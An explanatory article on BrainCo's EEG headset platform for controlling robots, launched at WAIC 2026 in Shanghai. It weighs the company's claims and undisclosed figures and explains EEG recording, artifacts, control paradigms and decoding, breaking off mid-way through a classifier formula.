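# BrainCo's thought-controlled robots at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference

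## What BrainCo showed in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 the Chinese company BrainCo demonstrated a system for directing a robot with brain signals. At the company's booth in Shanghai, someone wearing a headset that records the brain's electrical activity thought about grabbing a cup, and a robot arm reached out and grasped it. The arm also picked up an apple. The wearer pressed no button, spoke no command and, according to that day's press release (BrainCo, 2026), made no movement. The demonstration used BrainCo's Brain-Controlled Robot AI Platform, which the company calls a "training platform" in Chinese. It combines a headset, a program that interprets the recordings, and a connection to other manufacturers' robots.

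BrainCo held its launch at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai that combines a trade fair with a meeting on AI policy. The 2026 conference opened in the city's World Expo exhibition hall on the day of the launch, according to 东方财富网's *强脑科技WAIC首发脑控机器人训练平台 打通“意念控制”到“灵巧操作”全链条* (2026), a reprint of a Securities Daily article. Companies use the fair to introduce products. The guide to exhibits in Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026* (2026) includes office software from Tencent, translating glasses from iFlytek, and a game whose character visitors control through a cap that reads brain signals. BrainCo's exhibit was therefore not the only one to use headset control, but it stood out because the headset controlled a robot arm handling real objects.

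### Headsets, implants and muscle signals

A brain-computer interface, or BCI, measures brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Some BCIs use electrodes that surgeons implant in the brain or on its surface, close to the cells whose signals they record. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes implants of this kind. Other BCIs use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes that a headset holds against the scalp, so no surgery is needed. Hospitals have used EEG for decades to examine patients with epilepsy. The signal is weaker and noisier than an implant's, as eWeek's *BrainCo Unveils EEG Platform That Lets Users Control Robots With Brain Signals* (2026) notes, and that makes accuracy and reliability harder to achieve.

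BrainCo's best-known product, a prosthetic hand, relies largely on electromyography (EMG), the recording of electrical activity in muscles. Someone who has lost a hand can usually still tense the muscles of the remaining forearm, and electrodes on the skin there pick up a much stronger signal than any that reaches the scalp from the brain. In a brochure from January 2026, half a year before the launch, BrainCo (2026) explains that its bionic hand detects the wearer's nerve and muscle signals and converts the intended movement into movements of five separate fingers. The company still presents the hand as a BCI product, as it does its prosthetic knee, in which sensors and an algorithm adjust a hydraulic cylinder to the way the wearer is walking.

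The brochure also lists devices that do read EEG, including headbands for attention training, meditation and sleep. These monitor the wearer's state and respond with sounds, games or mild electrical stimulation, but none of them moves a machine. In the brochure, the products that read the brain are therefore separate from those that turn a person's intention into movement. The platform combines the two functions. The company's years of experience with the hand are only indirect evidence of how well the platform works, because the hand reads an easier signal.

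Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot. A conventional factory arm repeats a path that an engineer has programmed, so it misses the part if somebody moves it. An embodied AI system can use a camera to find a cup on a table and plan how to grasp it. This matters for a BCI because the wearer does not have to convey anything the robot can determine for itself.

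### From the headset to the arm

BrainCo's English press release describes the process in three steps. The user puts on the headset, which picks up brain signals. Algorithms then decode the signals to identify what the company calls "motor or control intent", and the software converts that intent into commands for the robot. BrainCo says the entire process takes under 200 milliseconds, but that cannot include putting on the headset or moving the arm to the cup. Chien (2026), in *BrainCo unveils brain-controlled robot AI platform*, interprets the figure as the time until the computer transmits the command.

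The other headline figure is ten minutes. In an X post dated 16 July, which the South African technology site Stuff (2026) reproduced, BrainCo wrote "Unlock brain-to-robot control in just 10 minutes" and said that users need no background in BCIs. Of the two figures, the English release includes only the milliseconds and the Chinese announcements include only the ten minutes.

BrainCo gave a fuller technical description in Chinese. The version published by the Beijing news portal 千龙网, *脑控机器人训练平台，10分钟解锁意念控制* (2026), lists five functions that the platform combines in a single graphical program: EEG acquisition, experimental paradigms, neural decoding, control mapping and robot execution.

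- **Acquisition** is the recording itself. The headset samples the voltage at each electrode many times a second and sends the values to a computer.
- **A paradigm**, or control paradigm, is the mental task or visual display that makes the user's choice visible in the EEG. The thought "I would like that cup" leaves no mark that a scalp recording could reliably reveal. The user therefore does something that does leave one, such as imagining a movement of the right hand, or looking at a target on a screen that flickers at a known rate.
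- **Decoding** assigns a stretch of the recording to one of several possible choices. Its output is no more than a label, for instance "option 2".
- **Control mapping** gives the label a meaning for the robot. A researcher decides that option 2 stands for "grasp the cup", and could just as well decide that it stands for "turn left".
- **Execution** is the robot's part, from receiving the command to closing the gripper.

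Textbook accounts divide the process differently. *Edge AI BrainComputer Interfaces System A Survey* lists the elements of a typical BCI as signal acquisition, preprocessing, feature extraction, classification and output generation. The three middle stages correspond to the one BrainCo calls decoding. BrainCo also lists the paradigm and the mapping separately, which an experimenter has to choose but a survey of algorithms can take as given. That fits a product whose selling point is configuration. Laboratories often assemble such a set-up from separate equipment and software, which somebody has to make work together.

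BrainCo divides the platform into an EEG sensing system, a software platform and the robot. The sensing system accepts several types of electrode, records from multiple channels at a high sampling rate and transmits the data wirelessly in real time. The software has built-in paradigms and decoding algorithms, so users set options instead of writing the underlying code. BrainCo says this is why ten minutes are enough. The platform connects to humanoids, robot arms and four-legged robot dogs from other companies, with more models to follow.

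BrainCo's announcement is aimed at researchers and developers. The Chinese text refers throughout to research and development staff, and its ten-minute promise applies to those with no BCI training. Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026), an English version of the announcement, also names the scientific community as the target. 紫牛新闻's *聚焦WAIC｜意念控制机器人仅需10分钟？* (2026), from the news service of the Yangtse Evening Post, presents the promise a little more loosely. It opens with ordinary people directing the arm after ten minutes and returns to research staff only further down. BrainCo did not present the platform as a medical device. A paralysed person who wants a robot to fetch a glass of water could one day benefit from what a laboratory develops on it, but BrainCo has not offered the platform to patients or reported a test with them.

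BrainCo launched a second product at the same booth, a system that collects robot training data and also records the operator's EEG. Some coverage conflates the two products. TechRadar's *Chinese company BrainCo unveils first 'brain-to-robot' interface for controlling robots* predicts that the control platform itself will gather data as its use spreads, whereas BrainCo's release attributes the data collection to the second product.

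### "Neuro-Embodied-AI"

BrainCo calls the idea behind the platform "Neuro-Embodied-AI". The BCI decodes intent, an AI layer refines it and breaks complex intents into steps, and the robot's own systems carry out the steps. In Chinese, the company's term corresponds to "three-part intelligence", which the industry has recently begun to discuss, according to 紫牛新闻. In the Chinese account, the AI layer also does some of the decoding, so the first two parts overlap.

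To pick up the cup, the system only needs to get something like "cup" from the EEG. The AI layer turns that into a sequence of movements (move above the cup, open the gripper, lower it, close it, lift). The arm's controller then calculates the angle of every joint, so the wearer doesn't have to control the joints individually.

A team from the telecoms operator China Mobile and Tianjin University exhibited a comparable system a month later. *脑控机器人正在走进现实* (新华网, 2026), by China Mobile's Hangzhou research centre, explains the reasons for this design. A conventional BCI tends to put out an abstract command code, the centre writes, but a task in a real room requires recognising the target, planning a path, adjusting the grasp and its force, avoiding obstacles and responding when something goes wrong. The centre attributes recent progress to pairing BCIs with robots that can see and move about,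 rather than to a sudden improvement in BCIs themselves.

If BrainCo's arm followed the company's scheme, the robot supplied most of the precision that the press release praises in grasping a cup or an apple. But it is unclear how much of the scheme ran at the booth. BrainCo has not said whether a camera located the cup or the arm replayed a movement that engineers had prepared for a cup in a known position, and the two would have looked the same to a visitor.

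### At the booth, in the video and on the list

紫牛新闻 reports that the demonstration at the fair used a robot arm, which grasped a water cup and an apple once the system had recognised the user's intention. Reports of the launch also mention humanoids, a robotic hand and robot dogs, but the evidence for the on-site demonstration covers only the arm. 东方财富网 has the same passage as 紫牛新闻 almost word for word, so the two reports count as one account, and the wording probably came from BrainCo. *强脑科技全球首发脑控机器人训练平台，10 分钟解锁意念控制* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, credits its description of the platform to the company's official introduction.

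The humanoids appeared in the launch video, where, according to Chien, people control them and table-mounted arms from a distance. Chien also reports that a company representative who has no left hand controlled a robotic hand by thought alone, but does not make clear whether this happened at the fair, in the video or both. BrainCo also sells a prosthetic hand that responds to muscle signals, so viewers cannot tell just from seeing a hand move which signal moved it. BrainCo has published no recording or technical note that would settle the question.

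Stuff gives the most eventful account, in which an arm pours drinks, passes them and hands food to the user, and a humanoid then performs similar tasks at a distance. Stuff calls this the company's demonstration, but the humanoid suggests that these scenes come from the video Chien describes, since the booth had only a single arm. A video is weaker evidence than a live demonstration, which has to work while people watch, even if the exhibitor chooses the task and the operator. A company can film a scene as often as it likes and publish the take that succeeded, and Stuff remarks that few companies show their failures to potential customers.

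In its texts, BrainCo mentions robot dogs only as machines that the platform can connect to, and no account of the launch describes one in action. Compatibility means only that the software can send commands in a form the robot accepts. The decoding determines how many different commands a headset wearer can give the dog and how often the dog receives the wrong one.

English-language coverage adds little independent observation. *BrainCo demonstrates brain-controlled robot AI platform* (Wessling, 2026) follows the press release closely. TNW's *China’s BrainCo showed a platform that lets you control robots* relays a South China Morning Post report and BrainCo's statement, and notes that the "world's first" label is the company's own. There is no reason to doubt that the arm picked up the cup, but none of these reports includes the number of attempts and successes at the booth or how long the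 operator had practised.

### What BrainCo has and has not published

Four days after the launch, Łysoń (2026), in *Chiny połączyły mózg z robotem. Teraz mają zrozumieć, czego chcemy*, listed what BrainCo had not disclosed: accuracy, the number of participants, calibration time, the share of wrong commands, and how the platform behaves in long use outside a controlled show. eWeek made the same complaint on the same day, noting the lack of detailed data on how well the system works across different users and in real-world conditions. None of these figures seems to have appeared since. The public record looks like this:

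| Detail | What BrainCo has made public |
|---|---|
| Type of sensor | EEG headset with wireless transmission; accepts several electrode types |
| Number and position of electrodes | "Multi-channel", without a number |
| Sampling rate | "High", without a number |
| Control paradigm | Paradigms come with the software; no names |
| Number of commands | No figure; the booth reports mention a cup and an apple |
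| Accuracy and error rate | No figure |
| Number of people in tests | No figure |
| Calibration time | No figure apart from the general "ten minutes" |
| Latency | Under 200 milliseconds, without exact start and end points |
| Compatible robots | Humanoids, arms and robot dogs from other makers; no list of models |
| Price | No figure |

The most important missing detail is probably the control method, because much else depends on it. BrainCo's English release describes the wearer as "thinking about grabbing a cup", which sounds like motor imagery, or imagining a movement without making it. The Chinese text refers more cautiously to EEG signals related to a specific task, which would also cover a display where the cup and the apple each have a flickering marker and the wearer selects one by looking at it. Both methods are legitimate and leave the hands free, but they feel different to the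 user, and the second needs a screen or lights. A picture accompanying Geekweek Interia's *Koniec kontrolerów i gestów. Nowa technologia pozwala sterować robotami za pomocą mózgu* shows a man in a headset sitting at a laptop with a humanoid beside him. The laptop might display targets or simply run the software.

A decoder's accuracy can only be judged alongside the number of commands it chooses between. Random guessing would be right half the time with two commands and one time in ten with ten equally likely commands, so 80 per cent accuracy would be unimpressive with two and very good with ten. The reported actions at the booth, grasping a cup and grasping an apple, would have needed no more than two commands, though the platform may well support more.

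BrainCo has not said whether the ten minutes include calibration, in which labelled examples are recorded from a user to fit the decoder to that person, or whether the built-in algorithms work for a new user without it. TechRadar writes that the system relies on vast amounts of training data linking specific neuron activity to specific commands. Nothing in BrainCo's announcements supports this, and an electrode on the scalp picks up the summed activity of very large numbers of neurons, so it cannot single out specific ones.

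BrainCo's brochure for the Revo 3, a robotic hand on display at the same booth, lists 21 actively driven degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), a control frequency of 500 hertz, a fingertip force of 20 newtons and a full-hand grip force of 70 newtons. Engineers can use these figures to judge whether the hand suits a task. The researchers BrainCo wants as customers for the platform have no equivalent specifications, such as the number of electrodes or the names of the built-in paradigms. BrainCo may have commercial reasons to keep its algorithms private, but these details would reveal little about them. In August, China Mobile and Tianjin University named two paradigms for their own system, motor imagery and the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP), which is the brain's response to a target flickering at a fixed frequency.

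## How a headset records brain activity through the scalp

BrainCo's headset picks up a signal that begins in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which is a few millimetres thick. When one neuron activates another, charged atoms flow into the receiving cell at one place and current leaves it at another. For tens of milliseconds, the cell has a positive and a negative end, like a tiny battery.

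The electric field of a single neuron is far too weak to register outside the head, so an electrode on the scalp picks up a voltage only when the fields of many neurons add up. Pyramidal cells, the most common type in the cortex, stand side by side with their long branches at right angles to its surface, so their fields point the same way. These fields add up when the cells are active at the same moment, but largely cancel when the timing is random. Neurons whose branches spread in all directions contribute almost nothing. The brief pulses that neurons send along their fibres, which some implants record, hardly reach the scalp because they last about a millisecond and seldom coincide. Neuroscientists usually estimate that several square centimetres of cortex, containing millions of neurons, must be active in step before a rhythm becomes visible in the EEG.

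A layer of fluid, the skull and the skin lie between the cortex and the electrodes. Bone conducts electricity much less well than the tissue on either side of it, so most of the current spreads sideways beneath the skull, and the little that gets through is weak and smeared over several centimetres of scalp. Neighbouring electrodes therefore record much the same mixture of signals. Typical EEG voltages are between 10 and 100 microvolts (millionths of a volt), while an AA battery supplies at least 15,000 times as much. A decoder can often tell an imagined movement of the left hand from one of the right because the two hand areas are on opposite sides of the head, but separate fingers of one hand are much harder to distinguish because their areas are close together.

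Responses to a particular event are smaller still. One such response, the P300, appears about 300 milliseconds after a rare event that the person is waiting for. In *Benchmarking the utility of dry-electrode electroencephalography for clinical trials*, Paillard, Bomatter and colleagues (2025) compared four headsets on 32 healthy volunteers and measured average P300 peaks of only 5 to 8 microvolts. Researchers make such a response visible by repeating the event and averaging the recordings. Averaging reduces unrelated activity by the square root of the number of repetitions, so 25 repetitions reduce it to a fifth. Each repetition also makes a person directing a robot wait longer.

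### From voltage to numbers

BrainCo announced the platform's sensing system without giving its channel count or sampling rate, and Wessling adds only that the headset at the demonstration was lightweight. BrainCo gives more detail in the published documentation for its 32-channel EEG cap's software kit. BrainCo does not identify the cap there as the headset used in Shanghai, but the documentation is the closest thing to a public specification of a BrainCo research headset.

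BrainCo's cap follows the 10–20 system, the usual scheme for placing electrodes, which spaces neighbouring positions at 10 or 20 per cent of a measured distance across the head. In each position's label, the letter stands for a region, and the number is odd on the left side and even on the right. The cap has electrodes at C3 and C4, which lie roughly above the areas that control the hands and are therefore the key positions for motor imagery. It also has electrodes at O1 and O2, at the back of the head above the visual cortex, where the response to a flickering target is strongest.

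One of the 32 positions is the reference. Voltage is a difference between two points, so the amplifier subtracts the reference electrode's voltage from that of every other electrode. Laboratories often put the reference on an earlobe or on the bone behind the ear, where there is relatively little brain activity. If the wearer clenches a muscle beneath the reference electrode, the disturbance appears in every channel.

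The amplifier has to boost microvolt signals without adding much noise. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Edge AI-Brain–Computer Interfaces System*, set the noise limit at one microvolt. They also recommend an input range of at least 50 millivolts in either direction, because the contact between metal and skin produces a steady voltage that can be a thousand times larger than the EEG.

A converter then turns the voltage into numbers. More bits make its steps finer, while a wider voltage range makes them coarser. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University's page *Wireless EEG Acquisition System* lists a system by the Chinese manufacturer Neuracle that accepts 375 millivolts in either direction. Its 24-bit converter has steps of about 0.04 microvolts. A 16-bit converter covering the same range without prior amplification would have steps of 11 microvolts, larger than a whole P300.

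The sampling rate must be more than twice the highest frequency of interest. Most rhythms that a headset BCI uses lie below 30 hertz, and Nguyen and colleagues set 250 samples a second as the minimum for research. BrainCo's cap offers 250, 500 or 1,000. Neuracle's system reaches 16,000, which is useful for some studies of muscles and nerves but adds little for directing a robot arm. A "high sampling rate" in an announcement is therefore little reason on its own to prefer a headset.

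Ordinary Wi-Fi can easily carry the cap's data. Its 32 channels, each sampled 1,000 times a second, produce 768,000 bits a second, assuming 24 bits a sample (BrainCo does not give the figure). The cap sends its data by TCP, a network protocol that resends lost data, so radio interference in a crowded exhibition hall would tend to cause delays rather than gaps.

### Gel, salt water and dry metal

The outermost layer of skin is made of dead cells that conduct poorly, and on most heads hair is also in the way. Conductive gel fills the space between the skin and the metal electrode and lowers the impedance, the contact's resistance to the signal. But a technician has to apply the gel at each position, it dries out during long sessions, and too much of it can connect adjacent electrodes, according to *Review of electroencephalography and electromyography research in robotics*. The wearer also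 has to wash it out afterwards.

Dry electrodes press metal pins or similar tips through the hair. Nguyen and colleagues give 10 kilohms as the usual limit for an acceptable wet contact and 150 kilohms for a dry one. In *Quantitative assessment of signal quality and usability of EEG and EMG recordings*, Yamaguchi, Kurashina and colleagues (2025) tested electrodes on the scalps of twelve adults. In many of them, the dry version stayed above 500 kilohms, the most the equipment could measure. Modern amplifiers draw so little current that such a contact hardly weakens the signal, but it lets in more interference.

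Paillard and colleagues, most of them at the drug company Roche, compared a standard gel system with three commercial dry headsets. Trained technicians at a clinical testing site in France fitted every volunteer with all four, on two separate days.

| Headset | Set-up (minutes) | Clean-up (minutes) | Comfort (0–10, 10 best) | P300 peak (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gel EEG | 23.6 | 16.6 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
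| DSI-24 (dry) | 11.0 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Quick-20r (dry) | 17.4 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| zEEG (dry) | 15.5 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

The dry headset did save time, although the comparison exaggerates the saving somewhat because the gel system had 11 more electrodes to fit. The comfort scores are more surprising, since manufacturers often advertise dry headsets as the comfortable option, but pins that press hard enough to make contact also hurt after a while. The evidence on comfort is mixed. In *Comparison between a wireless dry electrode EEG system with a conventional wired wet system*, most of the 32 participants preferred the dry headset. Fit and pressure vary so much between models that the label "dry" is a poor guide to comfort.

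Between 6 and 12.5 hertz, the dry headsets' recordings agreed well with the gel system's, and a simple decoder detected the P300 about equally well with all four. Below 6 hertz, the resting recordings were unreliable, and the dry headsets picked up much less of the fast visual response around 60 hertz. Clenching the jaw or moving the head also disturbed the dry headsets more than the gel system.

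*Systematic Benchmarking of a Dry Electrode EEG Prototype Against Wet Electrode EEG* (Pan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison for the two control methods that BrainCo's platform seems most likely to use. The team recorded 19 students with dry and wet electrodes at the same time, a few millimetres apart. With three flickering targets, the decoder was right 80 per cent of the time from the dry electrodes and 81 per cent from the wet ones, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. With imagined grasps of the left or right hand, it was right 72 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy differed far more between the mental tasks than between the electrode types. However, the team was testing its own prototype, and gel from the wet electrodes may have affected the dry ones.

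Average results can look good even when some electrodes make poor contact. *Multi-Center Evaluation of Gel-Based and Dry Multipin EEG Caps* covered 115 volunteers in six countries. Dry caps took 62 per cent less time to prepare than gel caps, but on average only 81 per cent of their channels were reliable, which would mean losing about six on a cap with 32 electrodes. The operator's skill and experience had the most influence on the result, which matters for a product aimed at people who are new to BCIs.

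Saline electrodes are a compromise that uses sponges or felt pads soaked in salt water. According to 西南财经大学's *iSense*, a leaflet for a Chinese research device, the pads soak for up to ten minutes and can then record for more than an hour before they need water again. *Electroencephalogram (EEG)*, an equipment page from Hong Kong Baptist University, describes its saline net as needing no glue or scraping of the scalp. These are suppliers' selling points, and neither document includes a measured comparison.

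BrainCo has worked on another compromise, a solid gel electrode that leaves no paste in the hair and that, according to its brochure, went into mass production in 2017. In an undated forum post seeking research partners, BrainCo offered a "research-grade" headband, the Focus1, with hydrogel sensors and Wi-Fi. But the headbands in the brochure are much simpler than the 32-channel cap. The company's registered EEG recorder has a single channel on the forehead, where there is no hair. The brochure also cites a test laboratory's report that the single-electrode signal of another headband matched equipment from g.tec, an established Austrian manufacturer, by more than 95 per cent. That result does not apply to a cap that has to make contact through hair in 30 places.

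For flickering targets, the cap's software suggests different positions for wet and dry electrodes. The wet selection has seven positions at the back and sides of the head, including O1 and O2. The dry selection includes O1 but not O2, and adds positions at the centre and front, farther from the visual cortex. BrainCo does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is poor contact between dry electrodes and the back of the head.

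### Signals from outside the brain

Each eyeball carries a small electric charge, positive at the front and negative at the back. A blink slides the eyelid over the charged surface and typically produces 100 microvolts or more at the forehead, several times the size of the EEG signal there. Looking to one side raises the voltage near one temple and lowers it near the other, so an EEG cap can easily detect the direction of a glance.

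Muscles produce faster signals. Clenching the jaw firmly can produce signals of hundreds of microvolts at the temples. *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG* reports that activity peaks at 50 to 60 hertz in the main chewing muscle and 30 to 40 hertz in the brow, and starts at about 15 hertz in both. Neck muscle activity peaks around 100 hertz. The lowest muscle frequencies overlap with the beta rhythm (13 to 30 hertz), which changes during motor imagery.

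*Interference of tonic muscle activity on the EEG* found that some muscles around the head stay active even when a person sits still, and that they contaminate the recording. *Sources of Variation in the Spectral Slope of the Sleep EEG* describes an experiment in which researchers used a drug to completely paralyse volunteers' muscles. Paralysis reduced the power of the scalp signal above 20 hertz by a factor of 10 to 200, so at least nine tenths of that power had come from muscle.

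Muscle activity contaminates slow rhythms much less. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* reports that recordings from paralysed and unparalysed people differed little up to the alpha rhythm, at around 10 hertz, but diverged at 25 to 35 hertz. After a calculation that makes each electrode's signal more specific to the area beneath it, contamination was slight at the centre of the head and heavy at the edges. A motor imagery decoder that relies on C3, C4 and the rhythms around 10 hertz is therefore fairly well protected, unlike one that uses every electrode and frequencies up to 45 hertz.

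Movement causes slower and sometimes much larger disturbances. When an electrode shifts on the skin, the steady contact voltage changes, and the trace can jump by hundreds of microvolts. Mains wiring adds a hum at 50 hertz in China and 60 in the United States. The hum reaches all electrodes almost equally, so subtracting the reference signal removes most of it. If one electrode has poor contact, though, the remaining hum can still exceed the brain signal.

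Engineers start with filters. BrainCo's software kit includes one that blocks 49 to 51 hertz and another that passes only 2 to 45 hertz. Together they remove power-line hum and slow drift, but leave blinks and the lower part of the muscle range. Many laboratories then use independent component analysis, an algorithm that separates the mixed channels into sources with unrelated time courses. An analyst or a second program picks out the sources that look like blinks or muscle activity and rebuilds the recording without them. Pan and colleagues cleaned their data this way after the session, but a robot's controller has to do it live, using settings from an earlier recording. The method also can't separate more sources than there are electrodes. The simplest remedy is to discard any stretch in which the voltage exceeds a limit, but this means ignoring the user for that moment.

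### "By thought alone"

Contamination usually makes a decoder worse, but it can also make one look better than it is. A decoder learns from labelled examples whatever distinguishes one command from another, with no information about where the signal comes from. Suppose a user tightens the jaw slightly whenever the instruction is to imagine a grasp. The muscle signal is strong and regular, so the decoder relies on it, and the arm closes its gripper when the jaw tightens. The user may believe that the thought did it. This is quite plausible because, according to *Dissociating neuronal gamma-band activity from cranial and ocular muscle activity in EEG*, muscle activity in the face and neck changes with mental effort and emotion.

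Some developers use these signals on purpose. *EEG-based AI-BCI Wheelchair Advancement* (Thapa, Paneru and colleagues, 2025) lists several wheelchairs described as brain-controlled that respond to blinks, facial expressions or muscle contractions. One starts on a double blink. This can be sensible for someone who blinks reliably, but it doesn't help a person who has lost that ability, and an electrode on the cheek would do the same job for less money. Thapa and colleagues present their own motor imagery decoder as an alternative and report 93 per cent accuracy on recordings from one person. However, they kept frequencies up to 100 hertz and did nothing further to remove eye or muscle signals, so the score alone does not show that the decoder used only brain signals.

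Experimenters can test directly whether muscle or eye activity explains the decoder's accuracy by recording both alongside the EEG. They put EMG electrodes on the forearms, jaw and neck, track gaze with a camera or electrodes beside the eyes, and check whether either signal differs between commands. A stricter test is to train a second decoder on the muscle and eye recordings alone. If it predicts the commands about as well as the EEG decoder does, the claim of control by thought is in doubt. If it does no better than guessing, the claim is much stronger, though the test doesn't rule out muscles that weren't recorded. Experimenters can also remove the electrodes at the edge of the cap and all frequencies above 20 hertz, then check whether the EEG decoder is still accurate.

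With flickering targets, the wearer normally looks at the chosen target, so gaze will match the command even if the decoder uses only signals from the visual cortex. The brain response is real, but an eye tracker could have detected the same choice without EEG. BrainCo's statement that the wearer made no movement would then be true of the hands but not the eyes. An experimenter can rule out eye movement by asking the wearer to look at a fixed point and shift only their attention between the targets, which usually produces a weaker brain response.

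BrainCo has published no muscle or eye recordings from the demonstration. Some research equipment makes it easy to check for muscle and eye activity. The iSense device, for example, records EEG and muscle activity (EMG) together and can synchronise with an eye tracker. BrainCo's cap has no channels labelled for eyes or muscles, but its software can store time markers with the EEG, so a laboratory could align the EEG with muscle or eye recordings from separate instruments.

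## How software turns brain signals into a command

The decoder can only recognise a few patterns that the wearer produces on purpose, for example by looking at a target. It cannot read the sentence "pick up the apple" from the headset's voltages, so someone who wants the apple but looks at the target for the cup will get the cup.

BrainCo's announcements mention built-in paradigms without naming them. *WAIC现场：脑机接口走到十字路口，强脑科技选择搭一座桥* (脑极体, 2026), published by a Chinese technology outlet on the day of the launch, names two, motor imagery and SSVEP. The article reads like promotion, so its details probably came from BrainCo. It lists the same channel count and sampling rates as BrainCo's published specifications for its 32-channel cap, so the platform probably uses that cap or a closely related one. The article does not mention the P300, a third common basis for headset control.

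### Imagined movements

When the hands are at rest, many neurons in the motor cortex share a rhythm of about 8 to 13 hertz, called the mu rhythm, and a weaker one in the beta range. Both rhythms weaken when a person prepares to move a hand, mainly on the side of the head opposite that hand. Imagining the movement has a similar but usually smaller effect. When a wearer imagines clenching the right hand, the rhythms weaken at electrode C3, on the left side of the head, and when the wearer imagines clenching the left hand, they weaken at C4, on the right. Experimenters usually ask people to imagine how the movement feels, because picturing it from the outside affects the motor cortex less.

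Imagining movement of the left or right hand provides two commands. Many research data sets add the feet and tongue, for a total of four, but accuracy falls with each addition. A selection takes several seconds, because the rhythm needs about half a second to start weakening and the decoder then needs a second or more of signal to measure the change. In *Robotic Grasping and Placement Controlled by EEG-Based Hybrid Visual and Motor Imagery*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used imagined hand movements to choose where a robot arm would put down a piece of fruit. To collect examples for the decoder, they showed participants an arrow pointing left or right and had them imagine moving the hand on that side for four seconds.

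If BrainCo used motor imagery, a visitor to the booth would have seen someone sitting still, perhaps glancing at an arrow on a screen, and an arm that started moving after a pause. 紫牛新闻's *让“意念”驱动“动作”！* (2026) describes a reporter trying such a system two weeks before the fair at a research institute in Suzhou, which built it for people recovering from a stroke. A screen showed a hand closing into a fist, the reporter imagined the same movement, and electrical stimulation closed the reporter's own hand. The hand stayed open when the reporter's attention wandered.

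### Flickering and flashing targets

With SSVEP, the wearer only has to look at a target. A target that flickers at 7 hertz makes neurons in the visual cortex respond at 7 hertz and, more weakly, at multiples such as 14 and 21. If several targets flicker at different rates, the strongest frequency in the EEG shows which one the wearer is looking at.

This method allows many more commands than motor imagery. In *High-speed spelling with a noninvasive brain–computer interface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) put 40 characters on one screen, each flickering at its own rate, from 8 to 15.8 hertz in steps of 0.2. After they recorded examples from each user, spelling took about one second per character, half of it for moving the eyes to the next target. Robot set-ups often have fewer than ten targets and use one to four seconds of signal. However, flicker is unpleasant to look at for long. In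 *Enhanced Brain-Controlled Mobile Robot Based on SE-VEP Paradigm With Single Stimulus*, Yan, Ming and colleagues list visual fatigue and interference between neighbouring targets as the main weaknesses, and propose a display with only one stimulus. Flicker can also trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, so laboratories exclude them.

If the demonstration at the booth used SSVEP, it would have needed visible flickering targets, such as squares on a laptop or small lights next to the cup and the apple. The wearer would have looked steadily at one of them for a second or more before the arm moved. A visitor could have tested whether the arm relied on SSVEP by covering that target.

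The P300 also requires a display, but the options flash briefly in random order. The wearer waits for the desired option, often silently counting its flashes, and each of those flashes produces a P300. The decoder averages the EEG that follows each option's flashes and picks the option whose average shows the clearest response. Farwell and Donchin's *Talking off the top of your head* (1988) described the first well-known system, which flashed the rows and columns of a grid of 36 symbols and selected about one character every 26 seconds. Later versions are faster, but a selection still usually takes several seconds.

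The P300 suits long menus better than a choice between a cup and an apple. With only two options, half the flashes would be for the one the wearer wanted, so the response would shrink unless an experimenter added dummy options to make those flashes rarer. With a P300 system, a visitor would have seen several seconds of rapid, irregular flashing before the arm moved.

### Which method moved BrainCo's arm

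The wording of BrainCo's English release suggests that the platform uses motor imagery, and so does TechNode's *BrainCo demos thought-controlled robots at WAIC 2026* (2026), which says the platform translates "imagined actions into physical operations". But a publicist might describe any BCI that way, and TechNode was repeating a newspaper report.

The more specific clues point to SSVEP. 脑极体 gives an example of control mapping in which looking at a 7-hertz flicker means "grasp" and imagining a left-hand movement means "turn left". The booth demonstration consisted of grasping. Geekweek Interia calls the device in its picture a headband. A band around the head could reach the visual cortex at the back but would miss C3 and C4, which are higher up. The headband description is weak evidence, since a caption writer may call any headset a headband and the picture shows a humanoid robot, not the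 arm from the booth.

SSVEP would also have suited a trade fair better, because most people can use it within minutes, whereas motor imagery takes practice and some people have little success with it. No description of the booth demonstration mentions flickering lights, but a reporter watching a robot arm could easily leave out what was on a laptop screen. SSVEP still seems somewhat more likely, though a photograph of the wearer's screen during a grasp could change that.

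### Decoding an imagined movement

Suppose a researcher wants the arm to fetch the cup when the wearer imagines moving the left hand, and the apple when the wearer imagines moving the right. The researcher records perhaps 40 examples of each, prompting the wearer with cues on a screen. A standard decoder starts with a band-pass filter that keeps only 8 to 30 hertz, the range of the mu and beta rhythms. This removes slow drift, the faster muscle activity and most of the signal from blinks. The software then takes about two seconds of signal from each example, beginning half a second after the cue.

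Next, the decoder combines the electrodes' signals to reduce background activity. In a simplified example, the rhythm from the left motor cortex reaches C3 with a power of 4 units when the wearer imagines moving the left hand and 1 unit when the wearer imagines moving the right. Unrelated background activity adds 20 units both times, so C3 measures 24 and 21, a difference that is easily lost in random variation. If another electrode records exactly the same background but none of the hand rhythm, subtracting its signal from C3's leaves 4 and 1. Real background activity never cancels this completely, but a well-chosen combination of electrodes can still make the difference much clearer.

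Common spatial patterns (CSP) is a method for calculating such mixtures from the examples. It looks for the set of weights **w**, one per electrode, that maximises

J(**w**) = (**w**ᵀ C_L **w**) / (**w**ᵀ C_R **w**)

C_L is the average covariance matrix of the left-hand examples, a table of the power at each electrode and how closely each pair of electrodes' signals rise and fall together. C_R is the same for the right hand. The numerator is the power of the weighted mixture while the wearer imagines moving the left hand, and the denominator is its power for the right hand. The mixture with the largest J is therefore strong for left and weak for right, and the one with the smallest J is the reverse. A computer finds all the mixtures at once by solving C_L **w** = λ C_R **w**, where λ is the ratio of the two powers. A 32-position cap with one position used as the reference yields up to 31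 mixtures. Researchers often keep the three with the highest ratios and the three with the lowest.

Every two-second stretch is now reduced to six numbers, the logarithms of the power in the six mixtures. A linear classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds them up:

score = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₆f₆ + b

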